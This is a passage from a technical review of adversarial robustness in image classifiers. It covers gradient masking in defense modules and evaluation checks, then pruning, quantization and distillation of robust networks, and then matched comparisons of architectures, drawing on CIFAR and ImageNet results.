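The idea is that small deviations from the mean contribute little to clean accuracy but carry much of an attack's effect. The function is flat near the mean, so its derivative there is zero, and it hides gradients in the same way that rounding does. An adaptive attack therefore uses a smooth substitute when computing gradients. RobustBench gives these results on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100:

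| Base network | Base, AutoAttack (%) | With MeanSparse, AutoAttack (%) | With MeanSparse, adaptive attack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-94-16, CIFAR-10 | 73.71 | 75.28 | 73.10 |
| Modified WRN-70-16, CIFAR-10 | 71.07 | 72.08 | 68.94 |
| WRN-70-16, CIFAR-100 | 42.67 | 44.78 | 42.25 |

MeanSparse appeared to add 1.0 to 2.1 points, but the adaptive attack brought all three networks below their starting accuracy. The losses of 0.4 and 0.6 points are too small to show that the module does harm. On ImageNet, the reported gain under AutoAttack was only 0.08 points.

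Adding a neural ODE block, which computes its output by numerically solving a differential equation, failed in a similar way. Its designers chose an equation whose solutions return to a stable point after a small disturbance. A WRN-70-16 with this block had 71.28% accuracy under AutoAttack. When the evaluation also included perturbations computed on the base network, without the block, accuracy fell to 64.20%. The base network scores 66.56%, so the block made it easier to fool.

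*Boosting Adversarial Robustness and Generalization with Dictionary Structure* (2025) proposes a module with soft-thresholding, which sets small values to zero and moves larger ones toward zero by a fixed amount. Its designers ran the appropriate adaptive attack, which replaces the derivative of the thresholding with 1 in the backward pass, and robustness remained stable.

They also compared the computed gradient with one estimated from small changes in the input, for networks with up to 50 layers, and the error did not grow with depth. This check can miss gradient masking, because a k-winners-take-all network would also pass it if the changes were small enough to stay on one plateau. The changes must be about as large as the perturbation budget to reveal that kind of masking. The adaptive attack is therefore the better evidence, although an outside team could still find a stronger attack.

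### Front ends and the multi-resolution ensemble

Other modules process the image before the main network receives it. VOneNet, from 2020, begins with a module that imitates the primary visual cortex. The module's fixed filters respond to edges of particular widths and orientations, and it adds random noise like that of real neurons. The later layers are trained in the ordinary way. Because of the noise, an attacker has to average gradients over many runs; otherwise the network would seem more robust than it is.

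Fort and Lakshminarayanan combined several older ideas in *Ensemble everything everywhere* (2024). Their network receives a stack of copies of the image at different resolutions, each with random noise and other random changes. Separate linear classifiers read several of its layers, and a rule called CrossMax combines their scores in three steps:

1. Within each layer, subtract the highest score, so that the layer's favorite class has a score of zero.
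2. For each class, subtract the highest score that any layer gives it.
3. For each class, output the third-highest of the resulting scores.

No single layer can push a class to the top by giving it an extreme score. But the output for each class comes from one layer at a time, and a different layer supplies it when the ranking changes. Fort and Lakshminarayanan reported 72% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100 without adversarial training. Their attacks from a blank image, with no limit on the change, produced recognizable pictures of the target class. Robust networks often have this property, so it seemed to show that the gradients were meaningful.

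Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, trained the network with the published code and then strengthened the attack step by step. Every attack had a budget of 8/255:

| Attack | CIFAR-10 (%) | CIFAR-100 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9 | 64.1 |
| AutoAttack | 61.8 | 47.9 |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0 | 34.6 |
| + computed with a plain average in place of CrossMax | 32.6 | 22.2 |
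| + gradients averaged over the random changes | 27.5 | 19.5 |
| + more steps, more averaging and a different loss | 11.3 | 13.8 |
| Best of this and a second attack for each image | 10.9 | 13.6 |

The largest drop on CIFAR-10 came from replacing CrossMax with a simple average of the layers' scores when computing the perturbations. These perturbations also fooled the original network, which shows that CrossMax had hidden usable gradients. The network still produced recognizable pictures even though the attack fooled it, so such pictures do not prove robustness.

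The first version of this evaluation contained a serious error. Its attack ran in several stages, and each stage measured the 8/255 limit from the previous stage's output instead of from the original image. Fort (2025) showed in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* that the perturbations could reach 160/255, twenty times the limit. The table comes from the corrected version.

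Fort maintains that the defense keeps non-trivial robustness within the proper limit. The corrected results support this, since ordinarily trained networks usually score zero at that limit. But 11% is far below both the original claim and the results of adversarial training. Although the evaluation used only 100 test images per dataset, the sampling error of about three points is too small to change that conclusion. The evaluation also didn't cover the larger, adversarially trained versions of the ensemble, because their designers hadn't released them.

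### Telling a real gain from gradient masking

These cases suggest five checks for a new module:

1. Train the same network with the same recipe but without the module, and train another with a plain block of equal size in its place. Otherwise the gain may come from the recipe or from the extra parameters.
2. Compute perturbations on the network without the module, or with a simpler version of it, and test them on the full network. If they work better than a direct attack, the module is masking gradients.
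3. Find every operation that is flat, discontinuous or random. Use a smooth substitute for the first two in the backward pass, or average over a neighborhood as large as the budget, and average over many runs for the third.
4. Increase the number of attack steps until accuracy levels off, add a gradient-free attack, and keep the best attack for each image, as Athalye and colleagues recommend. If two attacks each fool a different half of the test images, each reports 50% accuracy, but the true figure is zero.
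5. Test the attack itself. One way is to retrain the network's last layer so that every image is certain to have an adversarial example nearby, then count how often the attack finds one. The original attack on the multi-resolution ensemble found only 60%. A separate program should also check that the saved images stay within the budget.

Better general-purpose attacks can help with the fourth check. AttackBench, which *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) uses, runs gradient-based attacks on the same networks with the same number of passes. It compares the perturbations each attack finds with the smallest that any of them found. This identifies weak attacks, but if a module interferes with all of them, the smallest perturbation they find will still be larger than the true minimum.

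Feature denoising passes the first check and much of the fourth, and it also withstood attacks computed on other networks. Conditional normalization still improves on a well-trained baseline, but it has yet to be tested with a gradient-free attack. k-winners-take-all, MeanSparse and the multi-resolution ensemble fail the third check.

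## Pruning, quantization and distillation of robust networks

Adversarial training works best on large networks, but pruning can often remove most of their weights after training. In *HYDRA* (2020), Sehwag, Wang and colleagues removed 90% of the weights from a robust WRN-28-10 and lost only 0.3 points of accuracy under PGD. It is not obvious why training needs so many weights if a tenth of them is enough to classify robustly.

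### Why weight size is a poor guide

Pruning sets some of a network's weights to zero and keeps them there. The classic method removes the weights with the smallest absolute values and then fine-tunes the rest. Unstructured pruning removes individual weights anywhere in a layer. It saves storage but speeds up computation only on hardware that can skip zeros. Structured pruning removes whole filters, the sets of weights that each produce one channel, and leaves a smaller ordinary network that runs faster on any device.

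A small weight can matter a great deal for robustness. Suppose a score is 0.5a + 0.2b, and a positive score gives the right label. On a clean image a = 1 and b = 4, and an attacker can lower a to −1 but cannot change b. The score is 1.3 on the clean image and 0.3 under attack, so the label stays correct. Pruning the 0.2 weight leaves a score of 0.5 on the clean image and −0.5 under attack, so the attack now changes the label. Pruning the 0.5 weight instead leaves a score of 0.8 in both cases.

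Robust networks also have less spare capacity. In *Adversarial Robustness vs. Model Compression, or Both?* (2019), Ye, Xu and colleagues found fewer weights near zero in an adversarially trained VGG-16 than in an ordinarily trained one. When Sehwag and colleagues adversarially trained a small VGG network with 75% of its connections missing from the start, its robust accuracy was 26% lower, in relative terms, than that of the full network. The same cut lowered clean accuracy in ordinary training by only 8%.

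### Pruning a large network or training a small one

Ye and colleagues combined pruning with adversarial training by keeping two copies of the weights. One copy, θ, minimizes the adversarial loss. The other, z, may contain only the allowed number of filters. A penalty pulls the two together:

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\ell(\theta,x+\delta,y)\Big]+\frac{\rho}{2}\sum_i\|\theta_i-z_i+u_i\|^2$$

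Here i runs over the layers and ρ sets the strength of the pull. After each update of θ, the program sets z to the closest allowed version of θ + u by keeping only the largest filters. It then adds the remaining gap, θ − z, to u, so a persistent gap strengthens the pull. The network can therefore adjust to losing a filter before the program removes it.

The table compares pruned networks with networks of the same final size trained from scratch. It gives accuracy under PGD and, for the pruned networks, shows the best result from any of the larger starting sizes.

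| Final network | From scratch (%) | Pruned from a larger network (%) |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, width 1 | 11.35 | 92.16 |
| MNIST, width 4 | 91.38 | 94.77 |
| CIFAR-10, LeNet, width 1 | 10.00 | 32.41 |
| CIFAR-10, LeNet, width 2 | 33.29 | 35.55 |
| CIFAR-10, residual, width 1 | 34.40 | 38.01 |
| CIFAR-10, residual, width 4 | 44.99 | 47.19 |
| CIFAR-10, residual, width 8 | 47.28 | 48.00 |

The MNIST network of width 1 has the same layout as the smallest network of Mądry and colleagues, and like that network, it gives every image the same label when trained from scratch. Its 11.35% accuracy is the share of test images that show a 1. Pruning a larger network to the same size gave 92% robust accuracy. Gains this large occur only where training from scratch fails completely. Pruning adds 0.7 to 3.6 points where the small network trains at all.

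Changing how the starting weights were chosen rarely helped the small MNIST network train successfully. Ye and colleagues tried seven ways of choosing them, with several optimizers and ten random seeds each, and found only two settings in which any run succeeded. They also tested a version of the lottery ticket hypothesis, which holds that a large network contains a small one whose starting weights happen to be good. Copying starting weights from a larger network never worked at width 1, and at width 2 it worked for one of three larger networks.

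### Learning which weights to keep

Ye and colleagues still chose what to remove by size. Sehwag and colleagues let the adversarial loss decide:

1. Train the full network adversarially.
2. Give each weight θ a score that starts in proportion to the weight itself,

$$s=\sqrt{\frac{6}{f}}\;\frac{\theta}{\max|\theta|}$$

   where f is the number of inputs to each unit and the maximum is over the layer.

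3. Freeze the weights and minimize the adversarial loss over the scores. The forward pass uses only the k weights in each layer with the largest absolute scores, but the backward pass updates every score, so a weight that has dropped out can return.
4. Keep the top k weights and set the others to zero.
5. Fine-tune the surviving weights adversarially.

The search for scores takes 20 epochs, while the initial training and the fine-tuning take 100 each. The next table shows accuracy under a 50-step PGD attack for VGG-16 on CIFAR-10, trained with 500,000 extra images. The full network scored 51.9%.

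| Method | 90% removed (%) | 95% removed (%) | 99% removed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse network trained from scratch | 45.6 | 42.3 | 24.6 |
| Removing the smallest weights | 47.7 | 45.2 | 34.1 |
| Learned scores, best random start | 45.2 | 42.5 | 36.8 |
| HYDRA | 49.5 | 48.7 | 41.7 |

Weight size seems to be a useful starting point for choosing which weights to remove, but a poor final criterion. When the search started from random scores, it did worse than simply removing the smallest weights, both at 90% and at 95% pruning. When it started from scores based on the weights, it still removed nearly all the smallest ones, but it also removed some large weights and kept smaller ones in their place. Gradient masking is unlikely to explain the result, because under AutoAttack the network with 95% of its weights removed scored 44.8% and the full network scored 48.3%, a gap similar to the one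 under PGD.

On harder tasks, networks can be pruned much less before they lose robust accuracy. The robust accuracy of a ResNet-50 on ImageNet fell from 32.0% to 21.4% with 95% of its weights removed, and to 13.0% with 99% removed. Structured pruning also reduced robust accuracy far more than removing individual weights did. Removing half the filters of VGG-16 lowered it from 51% to 38.0% with HYDRA and to 34.7% with removal by size.

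The same search can find a robust network inside a non-robust one. Sehwag and colleagues took an ordinarily trained VGG-16 with 0% robust accuracy and used the adversarial loss only to choose which half of its weights to keep. The remaining half reached 43.5% robust accuracy without fine-tuning. Ordinary training had evidently produced usable robust features along with fragile ones, which fits the earlier finding that adversarially tuning only the normalization layers can give moderate robustness.

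### A separate rate for each layer

HYDRA removes the same share of weights from every layer. In VGG-16, the first layer has 3 × 3 × 3 × 64 = 1,728 weights, so removing 99% leaves about 17 to process the whole image. A late layer with 512 input and 512 output channels keeps about 23,600. HARP, a later method, learns a pruning rate for each layer along with the weights' importance scores. FlyingBird also lets the rate differ between layers, but it prunes during training. It repeatedly removes the smallest weights in the whole network and restores the pruned weights with the largest gradients.

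Papers on these methods used different networks, pruning rates and attacks, so their figures do not rank the methods. Piras, Pintor and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial pruning*, surveyed 26 methods and re-evaluated those with usable code, pruning 168 models in all. These are AutoAttack results for unstructured pruning of ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10:

| Method | Full network (%) | 90% removed (%) | 95% removed (%) | 99% removed (%) |
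|---|---|---|---|---|
| HARP | 49.48 | 45.40 | 45.69 | 45.50 |
| FlyingBird | – | 46.49 | 46.10 | 42.02 |
| HYDRA | 46.92 | 43.34 | 42.45 | 38.80 |
| Ye and colleagues' method | 44.42 | 43.68 | 42.56 | 37.21 |
| PwoA | 49.48 | 45.35 | 41.25 | 28.95 |
| Smallest weights, equal rates | – | 39.69 | 37.57 | 30.04 |
| Smallest weights, LAMP rates | – | 42.19 | 39.94 | 36.98 |

HARP and FlyingBird were the only methods above 40% with 99% of the weights removed. HARP's lead over HYDRA comes partly from its starting network, which was 2.6 points more robust. HARP also lost less from pruning at this level, 4.0 points compared with HYDRA's 8.1. On ImageNet, HARP led HYDRA by two to three points.

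LAMP provides much of the benefit of separate rates without extra training, because it computes each layer's rate from the weights alone. Combined with removal by size, it added 2.5 points at a 90% pruning rate and 6.9 at 99%, and nearly matched the method of Ye and colleagues at the highest rate. Piras and colleagues note that papers on complicated pruning criteria seldom compare them with removal by size.

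Structured pruning worked better in TwinRep than HYDRA's early results suggested. During training, TwinRep replaces each weight with the product of two learned numbers, which tends to shrink the weights that pruning will remove. After structured pruning removed 90% of the filters' weights, its ResNet-18 had 44.3% robust accuracy, slightly more than with unstructured pruning at the same rate.

At comparable pruning rates, AutoAttack results were 1.7 to 6.4 points below the PGD results reported in the original papers. The gap mostly reflects AutoAttack's greater strength. It does not show that pruning hides gradients, since Sehwag and colleagues' unpruned VGG-16 also scored 3.6 points lower under AutoAttack than under PGD. Piras and colleagues could not reproduce the published CIFAR-10 results for MAD and RST, falling short by about 5 and 15 points respectively.

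The ranking also depends on the perturbation budget. Among HARP, FlyingBird and HYDRA, HARP was the most robust to small perturbations and HYDRA to large ones, while FlyingBird usually led only in a narrow range around the standard budget of 8/255.

### How rounding removes or enlarges a perturbation

Quantization keeps every weight or activation but stores it with fewer bits. With b bits, a number can take only 2ᵇ values, so quantization rounds it to the nearest one. *Relationship between Model Compression and Adversarial Robustness* (2023), a review, concludes that compression can preserve robustness if the method accounts for it, but may reduce it otherwise.

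Rounding can defend against an attack by erasing small perturbations, but it can also amplify them. Suppose the allowed values are whole numbers. If an attack raises an activation from 2.1 to 2.3, both values round to 2 and the perturbation vanishes. If it raises an activation from 2.4 to 2.6, the rounded value goes from 2 to 3, so a change of 0.2 becomes a change of 1.

When activations are spread evenly between the allowed values, rounding turns many small changes into a few large ones. If the allowed values are 1 apart, a change of 0.2 crosses a rounding boundary one time in five, and the rounded activation then changes by 1. The average size of the change after rounding is still 0.2, but its average square rises from 0.04 to 0.2.

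Lin, Gan and Han (2019), in *Defensive Quantization*, measured how rounding changes the effect of an attack on activations in an ordinarily trained WRN-28-10. After the first layer, rounding to 3 bits reduced the relative difference between clean and attacked activations for perturbation budgets up to about 3/255 and increased it for larger ones. The reduction at small budgets suggests that the activations were not spread evenly, perhaps because many were close to zero. Differences also grew from layer to layer, so a small perturbation of the image could become large enough to cross rounding boundaries deeper in the network.

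Their remedy limits this growth by adding a penalty to the usual loss:

$$\ell_{\mathrm{CE}}+\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_{l}\big\|W_l^\top W_l-I\big\|^2$$

W_l is the weight matrix of layer l, I is the identity matrix and λ sets the strength of the penalty. If the penalty is zero, every singular value of W_l is 1 and the layer cannot enlarge a perturbation's Euclidean length. Lin and colleagues trained the network on clean CIFAR-10 images and tested it with a one-step attack at 8/255, with λ = 0.001 in the last two columns:

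| Bits per activation | Clean, no penalty (%) | Attacked, no penalty (%) | Clean, with penalty (%) | Attacked, with penalty (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 (no rounding) | 94.8 | 39.3 | 95.9 | 49.1 |
| 5 | 94.7 | 30.2 | 95.8 | 51.8 |
| 3 | 92.8 | 14.1 | 95.6 | 51.3 |
| 1 | 42.0 | 9.0 | 95.8 | 51.3 |

Without the penalty, rounding to 5 bits lowered accuracy under attack by 9 points but barely changed clean accuracy, so testing only on clean images would not reveal the damage. Rounding helped slightly when the penalty was used, adding at most 2.7 points to the 9.8 that the penalty alone had added.

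These gains mostly disappear under a stronger attack. With a penalty and 1-bit activations, the ordinarily trained network scored only 4% under PGD at 8/255. Adding the method to PGD training helped more, raising robust accuracy from 44% to 50% and clean accuracy from 86.6% to 87.5%. That experiment added the penalty and the rounding together, so it does not show whether rounding contributed anything. The experiment also predates AutoAttack.

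Rounding the weights causes a similar problem even on clean images, because each layer introduces an error that later layers can amplify. *A Layer-wise Adversarial-aware Quantization Optimization for Improving Robustness* (2021) measures a layer's error as the largest factor by which the change in its weight matrix can stretch an input. This measure can identify the layers that need more bits without using any images.

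### When rounding hides the gradient

Rounding is flat except at its jumps, so a naive attack that backpropagates through it gets a gradient of zero. Lin and colleagues used the standard fix of treating the derivative of rounding as 1 on the backward pass. *Securing LLMs in the Wild* (2026) adds that attackers can also compute a perturbation on a full-precision copy of the network and use it against the quantized one.

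The remedy does not help if another part of the network hides the gradient. Lin and colleagues reproduced an earlier defense that applies the tanh function before rounding to 2 bits. After PGD training, a network with this defense kept 71.0% accuracy under a direct PGD attack, compared with 50.5% for a full-precision network. Perturbations computed on a separate VGG-16 lowered the quantized network's accuracy to 61.6%. An attack without access to the network should not be stronger than one with access, so the 71.0% overstated the network's robustness. With a clipped ReLU in place of tanh, the quantized network reached 48.9%, slightly below full precision.

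Binary networks, whose weights are all −1 or +1, can also mask gradients by producing output scores so large that the cross-entropy gradient rounds to zero. Croce and Hein identified the same numerical failure in plain PGD. If the top score leads by 200, multiplying every score by 0.01 reduces the lead to 2, which restores a useful gradient without changing the predicted label.

*Improved Gradient based Adversarial Attacks for Quantized Networks* (Gupta and Ajanthan, 2020) used this kind of rescaling, choosing the factor based on the network's derivatives. An ordinarily trained ResNet-18 with binary weights had seemed to withstand PGD on 27.0% of CIFAR-10 images. Twenty random restarts lowered that to 17.9%, and rescaling lowered it to zero. In a VGG-16 with binary weights and activations, apparent robustness fell from 78.0% to 0.01%.

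Adversarial training gives binary networks real robustness, though less than it gives full-precision networks. Under the strongest attack that Gupta and Ajanthan tried on each network, three binary versions of ResNet-18 had between 39.3% and 42.1% accuracy, compared with 47.2% for the full-precision network. The binary weights need about a thirty-second of the storage, so losing five to eight percentage points may be acceptable on a small device.

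Attacks that use no gradients can fail on quantized networks too. When Sehwag and colleagues rounded their robust VGG-16 to 12, 8 and 6 bits, its accuracy under Square Attack rose with coarser rounding (64.1%, 71.7% and 75.4%), while clean accuracy fell slightly. The attack keeps a random change only if it improves the attacker's objective, and coarse rounding probably hides small improvements. The experiment therefore gives little evidence about the true robust accuracy, but rounding to 8 bits lowered clean accuracy by less than half a point, even though 99% of the weights had already been removed.

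*Breaking the Limits of Quantization-Aware Defenses* (2025) reports that 2-bit and 4-bit ResNet-34 networks were more accurate than the full-precision version on ImageNet under small perturbations, but lost accuracy faster as the perturbation budget grew.

### Learning from a robust teacher

Distillation trains a new small network, the student, to reproduce the output probabilities of a larger one, the teacher. In robust distillation the teacher has already had adversarial training, and the student must match it under attack. A widely used version, RSLAD, minimizes

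$$(1-\alpha)\,\mathrm{KL}\big(S(x)\,\|\,T(x)\big)+\alpha\,\mathrm{KL}\big(S(x+\delta)\,\|\,T(x)\big)$$

S and T are the student's and teacher's probabilities, and α balances the two terms. The attack chooses δ to make the student's output differ as much as possible from the teacher's output on the clean image. The loss resembles TRADES, except that the teacher's probabilities replace the correct label. If the large teacher network gives a blurry picture 60% for "cat" and 30% for "dog", the student learns to match those probabilities instead of giving 100% to one class.

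Other versions change how much the student relies on the teacher. IAD reduces the teacher's influence on images where its predictions seem unreliable, and AdaAD uses the teacher's outputs on perturbed images to compute the attack. PwoA, from the pruning benchmark, uses distillation to fine-tune a pruned network. It started from the same ResNet-18 as HARP and matched HARP with 90% of the weights removed, but scored 16.6 points lower at 99%, so distillation from a good teacher did not make up for the most severe pruning.

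All these methods produce one student per training run. ProARD, by Mousavi and colleagues, instead trains a shared network containing more than 10¹⁹ possible students, which differ in depth, block width and the number of channels inside each block. The teacher is the largest network, trained with TRADES for 300 epochs. ProARD then distills this teacher into sampled students over three stages of 120 epochs. The students vary only in width in the first stage, then also in depth, and finally also in inner channels. When ProARD sampled students of every size from the start, the most robust one was 14 points less robust on CIFAR-10.

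A small predictor estimates each candidate student's clean and robust accuracy from its dimensions. It is trained on 2,000 students whose accuracy was measured, and its typical error is about 0.7 points. An evolutionary search then uses these estimates to look for the best student for a device within a limit on operations.

The table compares the chosen students with separately trained networks, using accuracy under PGD-20. MobileNet is a family of networks for phones.

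| Network | TRADES (%) | RSLAD (%) | ProARD (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-10 | 52.6 | 52.6 | 54.2 |
| MobileNet, CIFAR-10 | 48.6 | 50.5 | 50.9 |
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-100 | 25.8 | 26.5 | 25.9 |
| MobileNet, CIFAR-100 | 27.2 | 28.7 | 27.8 |

Distillation with RSLAD added 1.5 to 1.9 points for MobileNet and less for the larger ResNet-50. ProARD did better than RSLAD on CIFAR-10 and worse on CIFAR-100, although its students had 6% to 25% more parameters. Its main advantage is therefore the shared training. Mousavi and colleagues report a 60-fold reduction in GPU hours for 50 devices, which would mean that the whole procedure takes fewer GPU hours than distilling a single student. That is surprising for 660 epochs of training, but the reduction should still be large. Mousavi and colleagues did not test with AutoAttack.

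### What the large network was for

The MNIST result weakens the claim that small networks fail because they cannot represent a robust classifier. A network with 2 and 4 channels can represent one with 92% robust accuracy, but adversarial training almost never found it when starting with a network that small. Ye and colleagues attribute this to optimization. In their account, small networks get stuck giving every image the same label, and extra weights help them escape.

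On CIFAR-10, optimization explains less of the benefit of width. The residual networks of Ye and colleagues improved by 14.9 points, from 34.4% at width 1 to 49.3% at width 16. Pruning down to width 1 kept only 3.6 of those points. Pruning to width 4 kept about half of the widest network's smaller advantage over a network of that width. Most of the widest network's gain over the narrowest seems to have required the width itself.

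HARP removed 99% of the weights of a ResNet-18 through unstructured pruning and lost only four points, which appears to contradict this. But a network pruned this way can keep most of its channels, each with far fewer connections. The positions of the surviving weights also carry information, about 8 bits per surviving weight when 1% are kept, which is a quarter of the storage of a 32-bit weight. Counting only the surviving weights therefore understates the capacity of a sparse network, and the uncounted capacity may explain part of its advantage over a small dense network with the same number of weights.

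The unpruned CIFAR-10 networks in the benchmark all scored below 50% under AutoAttack. None of these studies pruned a record-holding network, which would score above 70% and may have fewer redundant weights.

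## Whether architectural gains survive matched training

A better architecture has typically added one to five points of robust accuracy in these experiments. A better training recipe can add as much, and many papers change both at once. Researchers can attribute a gain to the architecture only if they hold everything else equal.

### What has to be equal

A matched comparison of two networks has to control:

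- size, in parameters or in operations per image;
- the number of epochs, the batch size, the learning rate, and the rule for choosing which checkpoint to test;
- the optimizer and weight decay;
- the loss and the attack used in training;
- augmentation, extra training images and pretraining;
- the test attack and its budget;
- the number of runs, and whether the reported score is their average or the best of them;
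- the effort that went into tuning.

Researchers can train every network with the same recipe or tune a recipe for each one. Using the same recipe shows what happens when someone swaps the network in an existing training program, but that recipe may suit one network better than another. Tuning a recipe for each network shows which network is best after tuning. This works only if every network gets the same tuning effort, and slow networks get fewer trials than fast ones from the same computing budget.

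Extra trials can also raise a score by luck. Suppose scores from identical runs have a standard deviation of 0.3 points. The best of ten runs will be about 0.46 points above the average, and the best of three about 0.25. A team that reports the best of ten runs for its own design and the best of three for the baseline would therefore show a gain of about 0.2 points even if the two designs were equally good.

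*RobustBench* holds only the attack fixed, testing every entry with AutoAttack. The entries differ in training recipe and often in training data, so a higher rank doesn't show that a network has a better architecture.

### How far one setting moves the result

Pang, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training*, listed the settings behind 21 published methods for CIFAR-10. Training lasted between 30 and 300 epochs, and batch sizes ranged from 32 to 256. Four methods used a weight decay of 1 × 10⁻⁴, nine used 2 × 10⁻⁴ and eight used 5 × 10⁻⁴. Pang and colleagues then tried all three values with plain PGD training on two wide residual networks:

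| Weight decay | WRN-34-10, clean (%) | WRN-34-10, AutoAttack (%) | WRN-34-20, clean (%) | WRN-34-20, AutoAttack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 × 10⁻⁴ | 85.87 | 46.43 | 86.21 | 47.58 |
| 2 × 10⁻⁴ | 86.14 | 48.72 | 86.73 | 49.03 |
| 5 × 10⁻⁴ | 86.07 | 52.19 | 86.97 | 53.26 |

Raising weight decay from the lowest value to the highest added almost six points of robust accuracy, while doubling the width added at most about one. If one paper had trained WRN-34-20 with a weight decay of 2 × 10⁻⁴ and another had trained WRN-34-10 with 5 × 10⁻⁴, the larger network would have seemed three points less robust. Clean accuracy hardly changed, so a team that tuned weight decay on clean images would have had little reason to avoid the worst value for robustness.

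With low weight decay, the networks learned faster at first but started to overfit earlier. Early stopping doesn't remove the difference, because the table already uses each network's best checkpoint. A weight decay of 5 × 10⁻⁴ still performed better when Pang and colleagues lowered the learning rate before overfitting began.

The choice of weight decay can change which of two networks scores higher. In one set of TRADES runs, WRN-34-10 scored 51.5% and WRN-34-20 scored 50.6% with a weight decay of 2 × 10⁻⁴, but at 5 × 10⁻⁴ the larger WRN-34-20 scored higher, 54.4% to 53.8%. These margins are small enough to be partly due to chance. WRN-34-20 scored higher at both values when the training attack used batch statistics in the normalization layers instead of stored ones.

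Other settings had effects of similar size. Replacing SGD with AdamW lowered the AutoAttack score of an 18-layer residual network from 48.5% to 42.4%, although Pang and colleagues tried AdamW with only one initial learning rate. Raising the batch size from 128 to 512 lowered WRN-34-10's accuracy under a 10-step attack from 56.6% to 50.2%. Increasing the learning rate in proportion to the batch size raised accuracy back up to 55.5%.

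Pang and colleagues also trained several architectures of similar size with the same recipe. ResNet-18, ResNet-18 with squeeze-and-excitation, GoogleNet and DPN-26 all scored between 48.5% and 48.7% under AutoAttack, while DenseNet-121 scored 51.6%. Architecture therefore made a real difference in one case out of five, and the effect was about half as large as that of weight decay on WRN-34-10.

### The shrinking lead of RobustResNet-A1

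RobustResNet-A1, the smallest of the improved residual networks of Huang, Lu and colleagues, needs about as many operations per image as WRN-28-10. Its lead under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 shrinks as the recipe improves:

| Training | WRN-28-10 (%) | RobustResNet-A1 (%) | Lead (points) | Share of errors removed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline, 100 epochs | 51.66 | 54.42 | 2.8 | 5.7 |
| Longer recipe with CutMix | 57.50 | 59.39 | 1.9 | 4.4 |
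| Longer recipe with 500,000 extra images | 62.80 | 63.70 | 0.9 | 2.4 |

The last column divides the lead by WRN-28-10's error rate. This ratio also falls, so the lead did not shrink just because there were fewer errors left to remove. Larger networks followed the same pattern. RobustResNet-A4 beat WRN-70-16 by 3.5 points with the baseline recipe and by 1.0 point with the longer recipe and no extra images.

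Only the baseline row is a matched comparison. For that row, Huang, Lu and colleagues trained both RobustResNet-A1 and WRN-28-10 themselves and averaged three runs, with a standard deviation of 0.29 points for WRN-28-10. For the other two rows, they trained RobustResNet-A1 but took the WRN-28-10 scores from other groups' papers, so the code and tuning may differ as well as the network.

Those differences can easily exceed the lead. In four papers, WRN-28-10 trained with 500,000 extra images scored 59.53%, 60.04%, 62.50% and 62.80%. RobustResNet-A1 leads the highest of these scores by 0.9 points and the lowest by 4.2. The comparison with the highest score is the more demanding test, but RobustResNet-A1 has had much less tuning than the older WRN-28-10, so 0.9 points could understate its advantage. Each score also has about half a point of sampling error, since the test set has 10,000 images.

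The baseline row also has a weakness, because its recipe used a weight decay of 2 × 10⁻⁴. When Pang and colleagues raised this to 5 × 10⁻⁴ in their TRADES runs, WRN-34-10 gained 2.0 to 2.9 points, and RobustResNet-A1 leads WRN-28-10 by 2.8. The higher value might help both networks equally and leave that lead intact, or it might help WRN-28-10 more. Training both networks with the higher value, or with the longer recipe in the same code, would settle this.

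### Benchmarks across network families

Comparing different families is harder, because a recipe that works for one may fail for another. Tang, Gong and colleagues (2021), in *RobustART*, trained 49 ImageNet networks for 100 epochs with the same augmentation and learning-rate schedule. They still needed two optimizers. Convolutional networks used SGD, while transformers and MLP-Mixers used AdamW because SGD would have made their training fail. (An MLP-Mixer combines information from different patches with fully connected layers instead of attention.)

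With ordinary training, transformers were the most robust to attacks among networks of comparable size, while convolutional networks handled blur, noise and similar corruptions better. However, ordinary training gives almost no robustness at the usual budgets. Against a combination of attacks, ViT-B/16 scored 22.3% at the smallest budgets, which were 0.5/255 for per-pixel attacks, but only 0.06% at 2/255 and zero at 8/255. Under PGD, DeiT was more robust than the convolutional ResNeXt at 0.5/255 but less robust at 2/255.

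Tang and colleagues also sampled several hundred networks of different shapes from shared supernets. A deeper last stage made these networks more robust, whereas adversarially trained wide residual networks should have a small last stage. A design that resists weak attacks after ordinary training may therefore be wrong for adversarial training.

Tang and colleagues adversarially trained only a few networks. Clean accuracy fell from 76.3% to 57.8% for ResNet-50 but only from 66.6% to 60.1% for ViT-B/16, and they concluded that adversarial training suits transformers better. However, the shared training recipe had given ViT-B/16 unusually low clean accuracy even before adversarial training. ViT-B/16 reached 75.1% with the heavy augmentation normally used for transformers, but standard adversarial training with that augmentation did not converge. The small drop is therefore partly due to a recipe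 that worked poorly for transformers in ordinary training.

Liu, Dong and colleagues (2023) objected in *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models* that such aligned settings leave out the strongest models. Their benchmark, ARES-Bench, covers 55 ImageNet models, including some they trained after testing many changes to the training recipe. It plots accuracy over a range of attack budgets, which shows where rankings reverse, as they do between DeiT and ResNeXt. They report that adversarial training works much better on transformers than on convolutional networks, and that Swin exceeds 60% robust accuracy at 4/255. They attribute Swin's result to its combination of self-attention and a staged layout.

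Models released with ARES-Bench did not all have the same recipe, however. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, used four of them to compare robust classifiers with human judgments, and describe how each was trained:

| Network | Type | Parameters (millions) | Recipe | AutoAttack, 4/255 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | Convolutional | 44.5 | Shorter schedule, SGD | 42.2 |
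| ViT-B/16 | Transformer | 86.6 | 300 epochs, AdamW, stronger augmentation | 49.7 |
| ConvNeXt-L | Convolutional | 197.8 | 300 epochs, AdamW, stronger augmentation | 60.1 |
| Swin-L | Transformer | 196.5 | 300 epochs, AdamW, stronger augmentation | 62.3 |

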